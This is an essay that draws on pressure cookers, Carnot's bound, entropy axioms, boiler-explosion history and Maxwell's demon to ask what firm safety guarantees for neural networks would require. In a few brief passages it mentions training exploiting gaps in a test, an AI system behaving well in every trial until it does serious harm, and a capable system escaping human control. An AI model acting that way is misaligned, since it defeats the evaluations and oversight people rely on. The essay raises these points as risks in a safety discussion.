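# Thermodynamics and structural engineering as models for AI safety guarantees

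## What is a guarantee without microscopic understanding?

The laws of thermodynamics limit what any engine can do, however it is built. Structural engineers certify bridges and aircraft from the measured strength of steel and aluminium, without tracking individual atoms. In both fields, people make firm claims about a whole system while knowing little about how its smallest parts behave. Developers cannot yet explain most of what happens inside the neural networks behind present-day AI. Some researchers hope to make equally firm claims about the safety of these networks before anyone can fully explain them. Whether this is possible depends on why the older guarantees work.

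A pressure cooker illustrates most of what matters about a guarantee without microscopic understanding. Steam trapped in a sealed pot raises the pressure, which raises the boiling point of water to about 120 °C, so food cooks in a half to a quarter of the usual time. A valve lets steam out once the pressure reaches a set level. The French physicist Denis Papin built the first pressure cooker in 1679, and the valve was added after several early models exploded. Both came more than two centuries before physicists agreed that atoms exist.

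### Two descriptions of one pot

A microscopic description specifies a system by its smallest parts. For half a litre of water in a metal pot, it would give the position and speed of more than 10²⁵ molecules, as well as describing the atoms in the metal. Nobody has ever written such a description, and a cook can manage with just temperature and pressure. Physicists call these quantities state variables. A few of them, measured together, are enough for a macroscopic law, which is a relation among them that holds whatever the individual parts are doing.

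The pressure of steam above boiling water depends only on temperature. Osborne and Meyers (1934), in *A Formula and Tables for the Pressure of Saturated Water Vapor*, expressed this relation as one equation for the US National Bureau of Standards. They started from a rough rule that physicists had long used, log₁₀P = A + B/T, where P is the pressure in atmospheres and T the absolute temperature. They then added correction terms until the curve fit measurements from four sources. At 120 °C the first two terms alone would give 2.12 atmospheres, and the corrections lower this to 1.96. The finished formula has seven numerical parameters, and Osborne and Meyers write that it "makes no claim to rationality". They did not derive its form from a theory of molecules. It is a phenomenological law, which means that people fit it to measurements and use it before, or without, deriving it from the behavior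 of the parts.

A fitted law can still be checked against other kinds of measurement. Osborne and Meyers checked theirs using the Clapeyron equation, a result of thermodynamics that relates the slope of the pressure curve to the heat needed to evaporate water and the volumes of liquid and vapour. At low pressures, their formula agreed with the measurements of heat and volume better than earlier appraisals had.

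Every such law has a domain of validity, the range of conditions over which someone has tested it or shown it to hold. The steam formula's domain runs from 0 °C to the critical point at 374 °C, where liquid water and steam cease to be distinct. The laboratories' results diverged near the critical point, and Osborne and Meyers warned that better data might force a change in the formula. No cooker gets close to that temperature, but a cook can leave the domain in other ways without noticing. The formula covers only water and its own vapour, so it leaves out the pressure of any air left in the pot. It is also no use to people who try to fry chicken under pressure in an ordinary cooker, because it is correct for water but doesn't apply to oil. Hot oil can go well past 160 °C, while the rubber seal in such a cooker typically has a design limit of about 121 °C.

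### Four kinds of claim

Someone who calls a pressure cooker safe may mean any of four things.

A prediction gives the value of a quantity under stated conditions. For example, the steam pressure in a sealed pot of water will be 1.96 atmospheres at 120 °C. One careful measurement could refute this. Predictions don't set limits by themselves, since the same formula applies to a pot in normal use and a pot about to burst.

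A statistical estimate gives the frequency of an outcome over many cases. *SharkNinja Recalls 1.8 Million Foodi Multi-Function Pressure Cookers Due to Burn Hazard* (US Consumer Product Safety Commission, May 2025) states that the company had received 106 reports of burns and that shops had sold about 1,846,400 of the cookers in the United States since January 2019. That is roughly one report for every 17,400 cookers. The ratio depends on how these owners used the cookers, so it could change if people began to use them differently. It also leaves out any burns that nobody reported.

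An impossibility bound rules out an outcome for every system of some general kind. For example, energy conservation limits how fast a pot can make steam. At 120 °C it takes about 2.2 kilojoules to turn a gram of water into steam, so a burner that delivers 2 kilowatts can produce at most about 0.9 grams of steam a second at steady pressure. No pot design can exceed that rate while the burner is the only source of heat. Such bounds are very reliable but often allow a lot of harm, since a pot with no valve can burst without violating this one.

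The fourth kind, which draws on the others, is a certificate that a limit will not be reached under stated conditions. If the valve can release more than 0.9 grams of steam a second, it can keep up with that burner, and the steam law converts temperatures into pressures on the wall. The certificate also requires showing that the wall can withstand those pressures.

Under the European Union's *Directive 2014/68/EU* (2014), which covers all pressure cookers, the manufacturer specifies a maximum allowable pressure. As a general rule, the pressure-limiting device must keep any brief surge to no more than 10% above that maximum, and the vessel must pass a water test at no less than 1.43 times the maximum. A cooker rated at 1 bar above atmospheric pressure may therefore surge to at most 1.1 bar and must be tested at 1.43 bar or more. Interpolating in the table that Osborne and Meyers computed gives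 steam temperatures of about 120, 122 and 127 °C at these three pressures. Because only about 7 °C separates the rated maximum from the test pressure, the certificate depends on the valve at least as heavily as on the wall. Manufacturers must also keep safety devices independent of other functions, unless those functions cannot affect them.

The four kinds are easily confused in discussions of AI. Suppose a developer sends a model a thousand harmful requests and the model refuses 999. The developer has a statistical estimate for requests like those in the test. Anyone who treats that estimate as a certificate is assuming a limit, and a set of conditions, that nobody has examined. The estimate is an average-case claim, about typical inputs or runs, while a certificate is a worst-case claim, about every input or run allowed by its stated conditions.

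Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a mathematical theory of how neural networks learn, which they name learning mechanics, is beginning to emerge. They describe it as favouring accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. If they are right, the theory will supply predictions, but somebody would still have to build the certificate.

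### What such a guarantee needs

The cooker's certificate works because four conditions hold together. The list is this reference's own analysis, not a rule from an engineering code.

1. A few measured variables suffice to describe the behaviour that matters.
2. People have tested the law across the range of use.
3. Someone has listed the failure modes, meaning the distinct ways in which the system can fail, and each has a known limit.
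4. The surroundings stay within bounds and do not search for weaknesses.

The variables can stop being sufficient, as when a pot boils dry. Once the last liquid has gone, temperature no longer fixes pressure, and the base can overheat while the pressure gauge shows nothing alarming. To prevent such overheating, the European Union separately requires manufacturers of heated equipment to restrict heat input and, where applicable, fluid level. Regulators could control the missing variable separately because they knew what it was.

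Engineers must test the metal, like the steam, across its range of use. Designers must base their calculations on documented properties such as yield strength (the stress at which metal begins to deform permanently), fatigue data and fracture toughness. Some steels become brittle in the cold, so the rules for judging whether a steel is ductile enough limit the test temperature. A sample must generally stretch by at least 14% before it breaks and absorb at least 27 joules in an impact test. The temperature of the impact test may be no higher than 20 °C or the equipment's lowest operating temperature, whichever is lower.

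The SharkNinja cookers injured people without bursting, because the lid could be opened during pressure cooking and hot food and steam came out. According to the CPSC, more than 50 of the 106 reports to the company involved second- or third-degree burns. A thicker wall would not have helped any of these people. Engineers knew of the general hazard. European manufacturers must fit quick-opening doors with a device that prevents opening under dangerous pressure, and iTeh's summary of *prEN 12778*, a draft European standard for domestic pressure cookers, lists tests of the lid's opening mechanism separately from tests of how the body and lid resist pressure. A product may therefore fail in a way that is already on a list of failure modes, and if nobody has listed a failure mode, the product has a safety margin against it only by luck.

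The last condition is easy to overlook in a kitchen, because steam presses equally on the strong and weak parts of the wall rather than searching for the weak ones. The people around the pot matter more. European Union law requires manufacturers to analyse the hazards of their equipment, but only under conditions they can reasonably foresee. Where they can clearly foresee misuse, they must design against it or, if that is impossible, warn the user. A certificate for domestic use does not cover someone who tries to burst the pot by blocking the valve and then looking for the backup valve. People routinely try to make neural networks fail in similar ways, and training is itself a search that can end up exploiting gaps in a test.

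### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of simple steps called layers. Within a layer, each unit, or neuron, multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers, adds up the results and applies a function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. In a language model, the input numbers encode text, and the output numbers give a probability for each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next.

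The stored numbers are the weights, and a large model has billions of them or more. The weights and the activity of the neurons make up the microscopic description, and they correspond to the molecules in the pot. Nobody can list the molecules, but anyone with the model's file can read every weight exactly. Simon and colleagues stress that the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity, since researchers can record each weight and each step of training but cannot easily follow how they interact. People therefore have a microscopic description of AI models without a microscopic understanding of them.

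The loss, L(θ), measures how badly the network does its task, averaged over a collection of examples, where θ stands for all the network's weights. A language model's loss is high when the model gave little probability to the words that came next. The loss is a macroscopic quantity in that one number covers the whole network. Because it is an average, it can be low even for a network that does something terrible in response to one request in a million.

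Training is the search for weights that make the loss small, and the usual method is gradient descent. The gradient, ∇L, records how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and the program moves every weight a small step the other way:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and outputs w times its input. If its only training example has input 2 and correct answer 6, the loss is (2w − 6)². At w = 1 the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16. With η = 0.1, the first step moves w to 2.6 and reduces the loss to 0.64. The second gives w = 2.92 and a loss of about 0.03, and further steps bring w closer to 3. Real training applies the same rule to billions of weights, usually with a small batch of examples at each step. Programmers choose the layers, the data and the loss, but they don't write the resulting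 behaviour, and no design drawing specifies it.

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to supply that drawing afterwards by explaining a network from its internal parts. They look for patterns of neuron activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as a language or a place name, and trace how later layers use them. They then suppress or strengthen a pattern and check whether the output changes as it should if their explanation is right. Simon and colleagues compare the field to biology and want learning mechanics to be the corresponding physics.

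### Why not wait for the full explanation?

Safety claims are often negative, for example that a model will not help with a certain crime or deceive its operators. A correct explanation of one mechanism in a network cannot establish such a claim, because another mechanism may produce the forbidden behaviour. The explanation would have to cover everything relevant, and no one can say when it will for large models. Companies release the models in the meantime. An explanation of one network may also need redoing after further training, whereas a law about a few measured quantities might carry over from one model to its successor, just as the same steam table applies to different pots of water.

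Simon and colleagues expect that powerful AI will need some regulation, and point out that a technology nobody can clearly describe is hard to regulate. A theory that identified the relevant variables would let lawmakers set limits on them. Simon and colleagues are also encouraged that working steam engines came before thermodynamics.

That history is less reassuring about safety. The makers of early pressure vessels learned some of their failure modes from vessels that blew up. Society could recover from those explosions, but it is not obvious that it could recover from every comparable AI failure.

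Simon and colleagues also want to understand the inside of the network. They want the assumptions of learning mechanics to eventually be explained from first principles, and they expect the theory to support interpretability. They also expect it to fail in many small-scale, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, which they accept in exchange for a simple picture elsewhere. That trade-off may be reasonable for a theorist, but a safety engineer would first want to know whether the dangerous cases are among the special ones.

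## How does thermodynamics bound a machine whose workings are unknown?

Any engine that runs on heat can turn at most a certain fraction of that heat into work. This maximum depends only on two temperatures, so the choice of pistons, valves or working fluid cannot raise it. The French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out why in 1824, although he was mistaken about what heat is.

### Carnot's argument

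In *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*, Carnot asked whether inventors could keep improving steam engines forever, and whether air or alcohol vapour might work better than steam. He wanted principles that would apply to "all imaginable heat-engines". A steam engine produces work as heat passes from a hot body, the furnace, to a cold one, the condenser, so it cannot run without something colder than the furnace.

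Carnot then imagined an engine that could run backwards, using work to move heat from the cold body to the hot one, as a refrigerator does. The reversal is exact only if heat never flows directly between bodies at different temperatures, because each such flow wastes a chance to do work. No real engine achieves this, but designers can in principle keep getting closer.

A reversible engine working between 450 K (about 177 °C) and 300 K (about 27 °C) produces 300 joules of work from every 900 joules of heat. Suppose an inventor claims that her engine gets 400 joules of work from the same heat. If she is right, 300 of those joules could drive the reversible engine backwards, returning 900 joules to the hot body. The hot body would then be as it was at the start, and 100 joules of work would be left over.

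Carnot thought heat was a substance, caloric, that engines move around without using up. On his view, the cold body would also be unchanged, because it would have lost as much heat as it gained. The spare 100 joules would have come from nothing, and the pair of engines could produce more work this way forever. Carnot ruled this out as perpetual motion, so no engine can be more efficient than a reversible one. All reversible engines working between the same two temperatures are therefore equally efficient, whatever substance they use.

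The weak point in Carnot's argument was its reliance on caloric theory. In a footnote, he admitted to assuming that a body that returns to its original state has given out exactly as much heat as it took in. He wrote that denying this would overthrow the whole theory of heat, but added that the theory's main principles needed careful examination.

An engine turns some of its heat into work, so the reversible engine above discharges only 600 joules to the cold body, and the inventor's would discharge 500. When the two run together, with the reversible engine running backward, the cold body loses 100 joules of heat and 100 joules of work appear. Energy is conserved, so Carnot's contradiction no longer arises.

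Rudolf Clausius repaired the argument in 1850 by changing the premise. *The Physics and Mathematics of the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Lieb and Yngvason, 1999) paraphrases his version: no process is possible whose sole result is to transfer heat from a body to a hotter one. If all 400 joules of the inventor's work drive a larger reversible engine backwards, that engine takes 800 joules from the cold body and delivers 1,200 to the hot one. Together, the two engines move 300 joules from the cold body to the hot one and change nothing else, which Clausius's premise forbids. The inventor's claim is therefore still false, though for a new reason, and Carnot's bound still holds. Carnot was wrong about the cold body, however, since he would have expected it to receive all 900 joules.

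Carnot had no formula for the bound. He did not even know whether heat falling from 100 to 50 degrees yields more work than the same heat falling from 50 to zero. The formula follows from the equal efficiency of reversible engines. The ratio of the heat they discharge, Qc, to the heat they take in, Qh, can depend only on the two temperatures, and physicists define absolute temperature so that this ratio equals Tc/Th. The work is Qh − Qc, so the greatest possible efficiency is

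1 − Qc/Qh = 1 − Tc/Th

For 450 K and 300 K this gives one third, the figure used above. It also answers Carnot's question, since the upper fall yields at most 13.4% of the heat as work and the lower one at most 15.5%. The bound applies only to engines that run on heat. Carnot set aside machines driven by wind, water or muscle, and an electric motor can convert far more than a third of the energy supplied to it into work without violating the bound.

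### Entropy without atoms

Clausius's premise rules out one process. Physicists found a quantity, entropy, that sorts all processes into possible and impossible. Lieb and Yngvason showed how to construct entropy without mentioning atoms, or even heat and temperature.

Lieb and Yngvason begin with a relation between states. State Y is adiabatically accessible from state X if some device can turn X into Y and then return to its initial condition, leaving the height of a weight as the only other change in the world. A falling weight can turn a paddle and warm a glass of water, so the warm state is accessible from the cool one. The reverse is impossible, because no device can cool the water with a raised weight as the only other change. Lieb and Yngvason also count violent processes, such as smashing a system with a hammer and reassembling it, or exploding a bomb in a closed container, provided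 the system settles down afterwards.

Their construction of entropy rests on six axioms about this relation:

- Reflexivity: every state is accessible from itself.
- Transitivity: if Y is accessible from X, and Z from Y, then Z is accessible from X.
- Consistency: two changes that are possible separately are also possible for the two systems taken together.
- Scaling: a change that is possible for a litre of something is possible for any other amount of it.
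- Splitting and recombination: dividing a system into parts in the same state, or rejoining them, makes no difference to what is accessible.
- Stability: if a change is possible with the help of an arbitrarily small speck of other matter, it is possible without the speck.

Lieb and Yngvason also need the comparison hypothesis, which holds that of any two states of the same system, at least one is accessible from the other. They did not find this obvious, so they derived it from further axioms about pressure and thermal contact. Their theory has fifteen axioms. Jos Uffink's critical survey, *Bluff your way in the second law of thermodynamics*, attributes this number partly to how much they wanted to prove, including that entropies add and that entropy is essentially unique.

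The construction works like a measuring scale. For example, a kilogram of water at 0 °C can be given the value 0 and a kilogram at 100 °C the value 1. The value of a kilogram at 50 °C is then the largest share of boiling water that one can combine with ice-cold water, one kilogram in total, and still end up with all of it at 50 °C. That share is about 0.54, if water's heat capacity is treated as constant. Simply mixing 0.54 kg of boiling water with 0.46 kg of cold water would give 54 °C, but a perfect engine running between the two could extract some of the energy as work and leave all the water at 50 °C. With a larger share of boiling water, no engine could bring all the water down to 50 °C.

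This number is the entropy, S, up to a choice of zero and unit. State Y is accessible from X exactly when S(X) ≤ S(Y), and the entropy of two systems together is the sum of their separate entropies. Lieb and Yngvason remark that if entropies did not add, people would have to "rewrite the steam tables every time a new steam engine is invented". Temperature comes last and is calculated from entropy. A body that gives up heat Q at absolute temperature T loses entropy Q/T. The inventor's hot body would therefore lose 900/450 = 2 joules per kelvin while her cold body gained only 500/300 = 1.67, so total entropy would fall and her engine cannot exist.

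Most of the axioms state that something is possible. All six, along with the comparison hypothesis, would hold even in a world where every state was accessible from every other. Entropy in that world would be the same for every state, so it would not rule out any change. The law forbids some changes only because of another axiom, which states that every state of a simple system can undergo some irreversible change. Anyone looking for a counterpart of entropy in another field therefore needs evidence that some changes there cannot be undone, as well as a way of ordering the states.

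The theory treats each system as a black box, but it covers only states of equilibrium, in which the system has settled down. The system must also be large compared with its molecules, though Lieb and Yngvason give no exact rule for how large. And it must be small enough for its own gravity not to matter, since two suns do not combine into one bigger sun with the same properties. The usual entropy of statistical physics counts microscopic arrangements. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) warns that when a system's parts are strongly correlated, this entropy may have the Lieb–Yngvason properties only approximately, for very large systems, or may need a fuller description of the state.

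### Why large numbers make the law reliable

Lieb and Yngvason, in *The Mathematical Structure of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, describe a law that permits no deviation. But a gas of only a few molecules does sometimes deviate from it. If a box holds ten gas molecules, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance at any moment that all ten are in the left half, as if the gas had compressed itself. The law looks exact because ordinary objects contain so many molecules.

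Suppose a box holds N molecules, each moving independently and equally likely to be in either half. On average the left half contains N/2 of them. Because the molecules are independent, their variances add up to N/4, so the typical deviation from the average is √N/2, which is a fraction 1/√N of the average. For 100 molecules that fraction is 10%. For 10²² molecules, about as many as in 0.4 litres of air, it is one part in a hundred billion, which no pressure gauge could detect. The chance of finding all 10²² in the left half is one in a number with about 3 × 10²¹ digits.

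Independence matters as much as the number. If every pair of molecules had a correlation of ρ, the relative fluctuation would be

√[(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N]

which approaches √ρ as N grows. A correlation of one in a million would keep the fluctuation at 0.1% or more, however many molecules the box held. The calculation also assumes that nothing sorts the molecules one by one, as the imaginary being known as Maxwell's demon does.

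The second law has a convincing statistical explanation, but Lieb and Yngvason wrote in 1999 that even the deepest thinkers had not yet derived entropy increase from statistical mechanics. By then, engineers had relied on the law for more than a century without such a derivation.

### Are today's AI models early steam engines?

This history has encouraged several AI researchers. In Princeton Engineering's *Statistics start to untangle AI networks*, the Princeton mathematician Boris Hanin says that the field is still in "the steam-engine phase of neural networks". He argues that tinkering produced the steam engine, but that nobody could have gone on to develop the jet engine without the concept of entropy. He thinks that laws like those of gases can describe the large-scale properties of neural networks, and the networks' size gives him confidence because of the law of large numbers.

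Size alone is not enough, as the formula for correlated molecules shows. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together to reduce one loss, so nobody can assume they are independent. Hanin's examples are also mostly about cost and invention. He expects theory to save developers the expense of tuning large networks by trial and error, and a jet engine is more powerful than a steam engine but not necessarily safer.

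Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares AI safety to the early safety of steam boilers. By his account, a boiler explosion on a steamboat at Norwich in 1817 killed ten people, and Parliament set up a committee. It recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, and also made "theoretical requests" for long-term research into the laws of gases. Thermodynamics followed within decades. Hoogland compares the valves to the guardrails on AI models and the pressure tests to evaluations of dangerous capabilities. He thinks such measures will eventually not be enough without a deeper theory.

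The explosion and the committee are real. According to the historical study *The “Norwich Explosion” of 1817*, the boiler burst on Good Friday just as the boat left Foundry Bridge. The local newspaper reported eight people killed at once, and the inquest recorded nine deaths after searchers found the body of a two-year-old boy in the river. Hansard records that by July the MP who had called for the inquiry put the death toll at eleven.

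The theoretical requests are harder to find. Partington's *An historical and descriptive account of the steam engine* (1822) includes the committee's report and a summary of the evidence. The committee concluded that the boiler was badly built from unsuitable material and that someone had overloaded the safety valve. It proposed regulations and asked for a bill to enforce them, but requested no research into heat or gases. Hoogland is right that the trend was already visible. John Taylor testified that the average Cornish engine raised about 20 million pounds of water by one foot for each bushel of coal, and that the best high-pressure engines managed 43 to 45 million. If a bushel held about 40 kg of good coal, efficiency had risen from roughly 2% to 5%. Engineers had doubled the work their engines did per bushel without a theory, and the engines were still far below the bound that Carnot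 would discover seven years later.

### What kept boilers from bursting

Carnot's bound limits the work that an engine can extract from heat, so it could not have prevented the deaths at Norwich. A bursting boiler extracts very little useful work, and its explosion raises entropy, so the second law permits it. If anything, the bound gave engineers a reason to run boilers more dangerously, because hotter steam raises 1 − Tc/Th but also presses harder on the boiler. Steam above boiling water at 450 K has a pressure of about nine atmospheres. Carnot himself thought that people had greatly exaggerated the danger of steam engines on ships.

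The committee's remedies dealt with the boiler itself. At Norwich, someone had replaced one wrought-iron end of the boiler with cast iron. Several witnesses explained that wrought iron usually tears open, while cast iron flies apart like a shell. The committee proposed:

- wrought iron or copper for every boiler on a passenger steamboat;
- an inspection by a skilled engineer, including a trial of the boiler's strength;
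- two safety valves, one of them out of the engine-man's reach;
- valves set to open at no more than a third of the pressure that the boiler had withstood in its trial, and no more than a sixth of its calculated strength;
- a penalty for anyone who put extra weight on a valve.

The valve was locked to keep people from tampering with it. One witness said that a man who wanted a good start sat on the safety valve of a high-pressure engine, and the boiler blew up, killing and wounding many people. Another told of a boatman who swore to beat a rival steamer or blow up his boiler trying.

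The engineers disagreed about the rest. Arthur Woolf and several Cornish witnesses preferred cast iron, because foundries could make it much thicker. Timothy Bramah warned that a boiler built for 100 pounds per square inch and tested at 200 might later break at 40, because the test had damaged it. Taylor had used a boiler with cast-iron parts that passed a cold-water test at 100 pounds and then broke under less than 20 pounds of steam, because the fire had heated the metal unevenly, which the cold test did not reproduce. Evaluations of AI models have the same weakness if conditions in use differ from those in the tests.

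Good rules also did not take effect by themselves. The House of Commons gave the bill a second reading, then postponed further consideration for three months, a customary way of dropping a bill. In the United States, a Philadelphia panel studied the same problem in 1817. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the panel could not decide why boilers exploded, but it too recommended boiler tests and two valves, one of them locked. Over three decades, 185 steamboats blew up on the country's western waters.

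Thermodynamics did not end boiler explosions either. In the 1860s, a decade after Clausius's repair, Britain recorded nearly 500 of them, which killed more than 700 people. By then engineers and mill owners in Manchester had founded an association to have experienced engineers inspect boilers regularly. These inspectors needed to know about the strength and wear of metal, which the efficiency bound leaves out.

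### Learning from explosions

Critics of the steam-engine comparison object that AI developers, unlike boiler makers, might not get a second attempt if a highly capable system escaped human control. Defenders reply that developers will train and test many weaker systems first, so they can correct their methods before the stakes are that high.

That reply works only if the serious failures show up in the weaker systems. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle and reportedly crashed it into a wall because it had no proper brakes. Earlier steam engines were stationary and pumped water, so decades of experience with them had given nobody a reason to think about brakes.

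Boilers differed in how much warning they gave. Bryan Donkin, one of the engineers who examined the Norwich wreck, told the committee that the riveted joints of low-pressure boilers gave way or let steam through long before there was any danger. That was not always true. In 1811 a low-pressure boiler scalded six men in a Cornish mine, three of them fatally. But engineers could often learn from a leak. Taylor's boiler, by contrast, passed its test and then broke at a fifth of the test pressure. Developers would have just as little warning from an AI system that behaved well in every trial until it did serious harm.

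## Can an intelligent agent get around a macroscopic law?

People test the second law of thermodynamics with pistons, weights and flames, which act on enormous numbers of molecules at once. In an 1867 letter to his colleague Peter Guthrie Tait, the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a being that could act on molecules one at a time. He published the idea in *Theory of Heat* in 1871, and the being became known as Maxwell's demon.

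The demon guards a hole in a partition that divides a box of gas. The gas has the same temperature throughout, but some molecules move faster than others. In the usual version, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Processing and Thermodynamic Entropy*, the demon opens and closes a frictionless shutter so that only fast molecules pass to the left and only slow ones to the right. The left side heats up and the right side cools, although the demon has done no work. An ordinary heat engine could then run on the temperature difference, turning heat from a gas that started at a single temperature into work.

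Nothing in this story violates mechanics or the conservation of energy. Maxwell was attacking the assumption that nobody can observe and handle single molecules. He concluded that the second law is only statistically valid, and that people cannot break it because their senses and tools are too coarse. If he was right, the law might stop holding once somebody built better instruments.

In 1914 the Polish physicist Marian Smoluchowski replaced Maxwell's demon with a trapdoor on a gentle spring, which fast molecules could push open from one side only, and explained why it would fail. A trapdoor that yields to a single molecule also picks up energy from the collisions. Before long it is as warm as the gas and flaps at random, letting molecules through equally in both directions. But Smoluchowski allowed that such a device might work regularly "if it were appropriately operated by intelligent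 beings".

### One molecule and one bit

In 1929 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard examined that exception with the simplest engine he could devise. It is a box that holds one molecule and stays in contact with surroundings at temperature T, which physicists call a heat bath. Its cycle has four steps:

1. The operator slides a partition into the middle of the box, trapping the molecule on one side.
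2. The operator finds out which side the molecule is on.
3. The operator attaches a weight to the partition so that the molecule, by striking the partition and pushing it towards the empty side, lifts the weight.
4. When the molecule has the whole box again, the operator removes the partition.

A gas of one molecule in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. If the volume grows slowly from half the box to the whole box, V₀, the work is

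W = ∫ (kT/V) dV, from V₀/2 to V₀, = kT ln 2

At 300 K this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The molecule gives up this energy but does not slow down, because the bath replaces it. Each cycle therefore turns heat from a single bath into work, which the second law forbids if nothing else changes. Lifting a 100-gram apple by one metre would take about 3.4 × 10²⁰ cycles, but nothing limits the number of cycles.

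The operator has to know which side the molecule is on to attach the weight correctly. This knowledge is one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Szilard argued that gaining the bit must produce at least as much entropy as using it removes. He assumed that the second law holds, ruled out the other steps as the source of this entropy, and concluded that the measurement must produce it. He did not derive this result from mechanics.

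The physicists Dennis Gabor and Léon Brillouin later tried to show where the process uses up energy. An operator who shines a light into the box has to distinguish the scattered light from the glow of the warm box, which takes a photon with more energy than the engine will yield. The argument works for measurements made with light, but it does not cover every method.

### What it costs to clear a memory

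Rolf Landauer of IBM placed the energy requirement at a different step, erasing memory, though he was studying computers rather than demons. In 1961 he considered a machine that resets a bit to zero whatever its previous value. The reset turns two possible memory states into one. The laws of mechanics never merge two detailed states of the world, so the difference between them must survive in the surroundings, usually as heat. For a bit equally likely to be zero or one, the minimum heat released is kT ln 2, which equals the work Szilard's engine yields.

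A one-molecule box can also serve as the memory, with the left side standing for zero and the right side for one. To reset it to zero, someone removes the partition, reinserts it at the far right and pushes it slowly back to the middle. The molecule ends up on the left whichever side it started on, and pushing against its pressure takes at least kT ln 2 of work.

Charles Bennett, also at IBM, applied this to the demon in 1982. He described a small magnet that could record the molecule's side while wasting as little energy as one liked, provided it started in a known state. Measurement therefore need not waste any energy. But after the engine has run, the magnet still records where the molecule was, and the demon must clear that record before it can start an identical cycle. The physicist Oliver Penrose had reached a similar conclusion in 1970. His demon keeps filling its memory until it must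 either stop or erase the records, which does waste energy.

A blank memory can therefore serve as fuel, though a very poor one. At 300 K, a demon with an empty one-terabyte drive could extract at most about 23 billionths of a joule before the drive was full. Compressing the records would not help on average, because they are random strings, which rarely compress.

### Does the resolution assume what it defends?

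In *Exorcist XIV* (1999), the philosophers John Earman and John Norton argue that appeals to information do very little to defend the second law against the demon. If the demon and the gas together form an ordinary thermal system, the second law already applies to them and the demon must fail, whatever anyone believes about memory. If they do not, defending the law requires a new principle, which must be justified without assuming the law. Earman and Norton found no such justification in the literature, and thought Szilard and Brillouin had defended the second law only by assuming it.

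Earman and Norton also point to imaginary demons that do not seem to process information. In 1992 the physicists Zhang and Zhang described a force field that depends on a molecule's velocity and sorts the gas by itself. It has no memory to clear, so Landauer's principle does not obviously apply. The field does not obey Hamiltonian mechanics, the standard form of mechanics, and Earman and Norton accept that it may not exist in nature. But in that case the demon is ruled out by Hamiltonian mechanics, rather than by any entropy produced in processing information.

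In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, Bennett partly concedes the objection, agreeing that Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law. He thinks it still has explanatory value because people want to know exactly why the demon fails, and physicists as good as John von Neumann had looked for the entropy increase in the wrong place. Bub (2002), in *Maxwell's Demon and the Thermodynamics of Computation*, likewise argues that acquiring information need not increase entropy in principle, while destroying it does.

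Part of the dispute concerns a program that Earman and Norton proposed for the demon, which runs one routine if the molecule is on the left and another if it is on the right. The right-hand routine ends by changing the memory from "right" to "left". Because that routine runs only when the memory holds "right", the change seems to dissipate no energy, and if measurement dissipates none either, the demon has broken the law. Earman and Norton took this as a reason to doubt that measurement can occur without dissipation. Bennett answered that both routines end by returning to the same first instruction. At that point, nothing in the demon's memory shows which routine it came from, so two histories have merged. This merging is an erasure, which dissipates kT ln 2 of energy on average.

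In *Eaters of the Lotus*, Norton argues that physicists have established Landauer's principle only for a restricted class of erasure processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a 2007 proof by Groisman, Ladyman, Short and Presnell that openly assumes a version of the second law, and so accepts one side of the dilemma.

Earman and Norton's objection is strong as a point about explanation, but it gives no reason to expect a working demon. It does mean confidence in the second law has to come from mechanics and experiment, because tracing the entropy increase to the demon's memory only shows where entropy would have to rise if the law holds.

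### A second law that counts information

Sagawa and Ueda (2007), in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*, wrote the agent's information into the law. For a system at one temperature, the ordinary second law limits the work to the fall in free energy, F, which is the part of a system's energy available for work at that temperature. With an agent who measures the system and then acts on the result, the limit becomes

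W ≤ −ΔF + kT I

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much the agent learns about the system from the measurement. It is zero for a useless measurement and ln 2, or about 0.69, for a perfect one-bit measurement. Szilard's engine returns to its initial state, so ΔF is zero and the limit is kT ln 2, which the engine reaches if it runs slowly enough.

The limit depends on the state of the system and the measurement, but not on what the agent does afterwards. Two demons that make the same measurement therefore face the same limit, although the more intelligent one will probably get closer to it.

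Sagawa and Ueda also added a term for information to Carnot's bound on the work from heat Qh:

W ≤ (1 − Tc/Th) Qh + kTc I

The inventor's claim of 400 joules of work from 900 joules of heat, between 450 K and 300 K, exceeded Carnot's bound by 100 joules. A demon could make her engine possible, but it would have to gather at least 3.5 × 10²² bits, enough to fill more than four billion one-terabyte drives. Erasing those drives at 300 K would then take at least 100 joules of work. A macroscopic law can therefore hold against an intelligent agent if the accounting includes the agent's information.

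*Universal validity of the second law of information thermodynamics* (2023) lists several assumptions behind Sagawa and Ueda's original derivation, calls one of them physically unrealistic, and derives limits for processes that need not satisfy them. In *The Second Law of Thermodynamics and Quantum Feedback Control* (2009), Jacobs treated the controller as a quantum system and found that the second law still held for the controller and the system it controls taken together.

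### Building a demon

In *Information heat engine*, Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010) built a working version of the demon. They joined two polystyrene beads, each 287 nanometres across, and pinned them to a glass surface so that the pair could rotate. Electric fields gave the pair an energy landscape like a spiral staircase, with a step every quarter turn. Collisions with the surrounding water made the pair jump between steps at random, more often down than up.

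Every 44 milliseconds, a camera and computer measured the particle's angle. If the particle happened to climb into a chosen region, the computer shifted the staircase so that the particle would settle on the next step up instead of slipping back. Otherwise the computer did nothing. The particle climbed the staircase when the computer reacted quickly, but drifted down as usual when the computer reacted too slowly, because the measurement was out of date by then.

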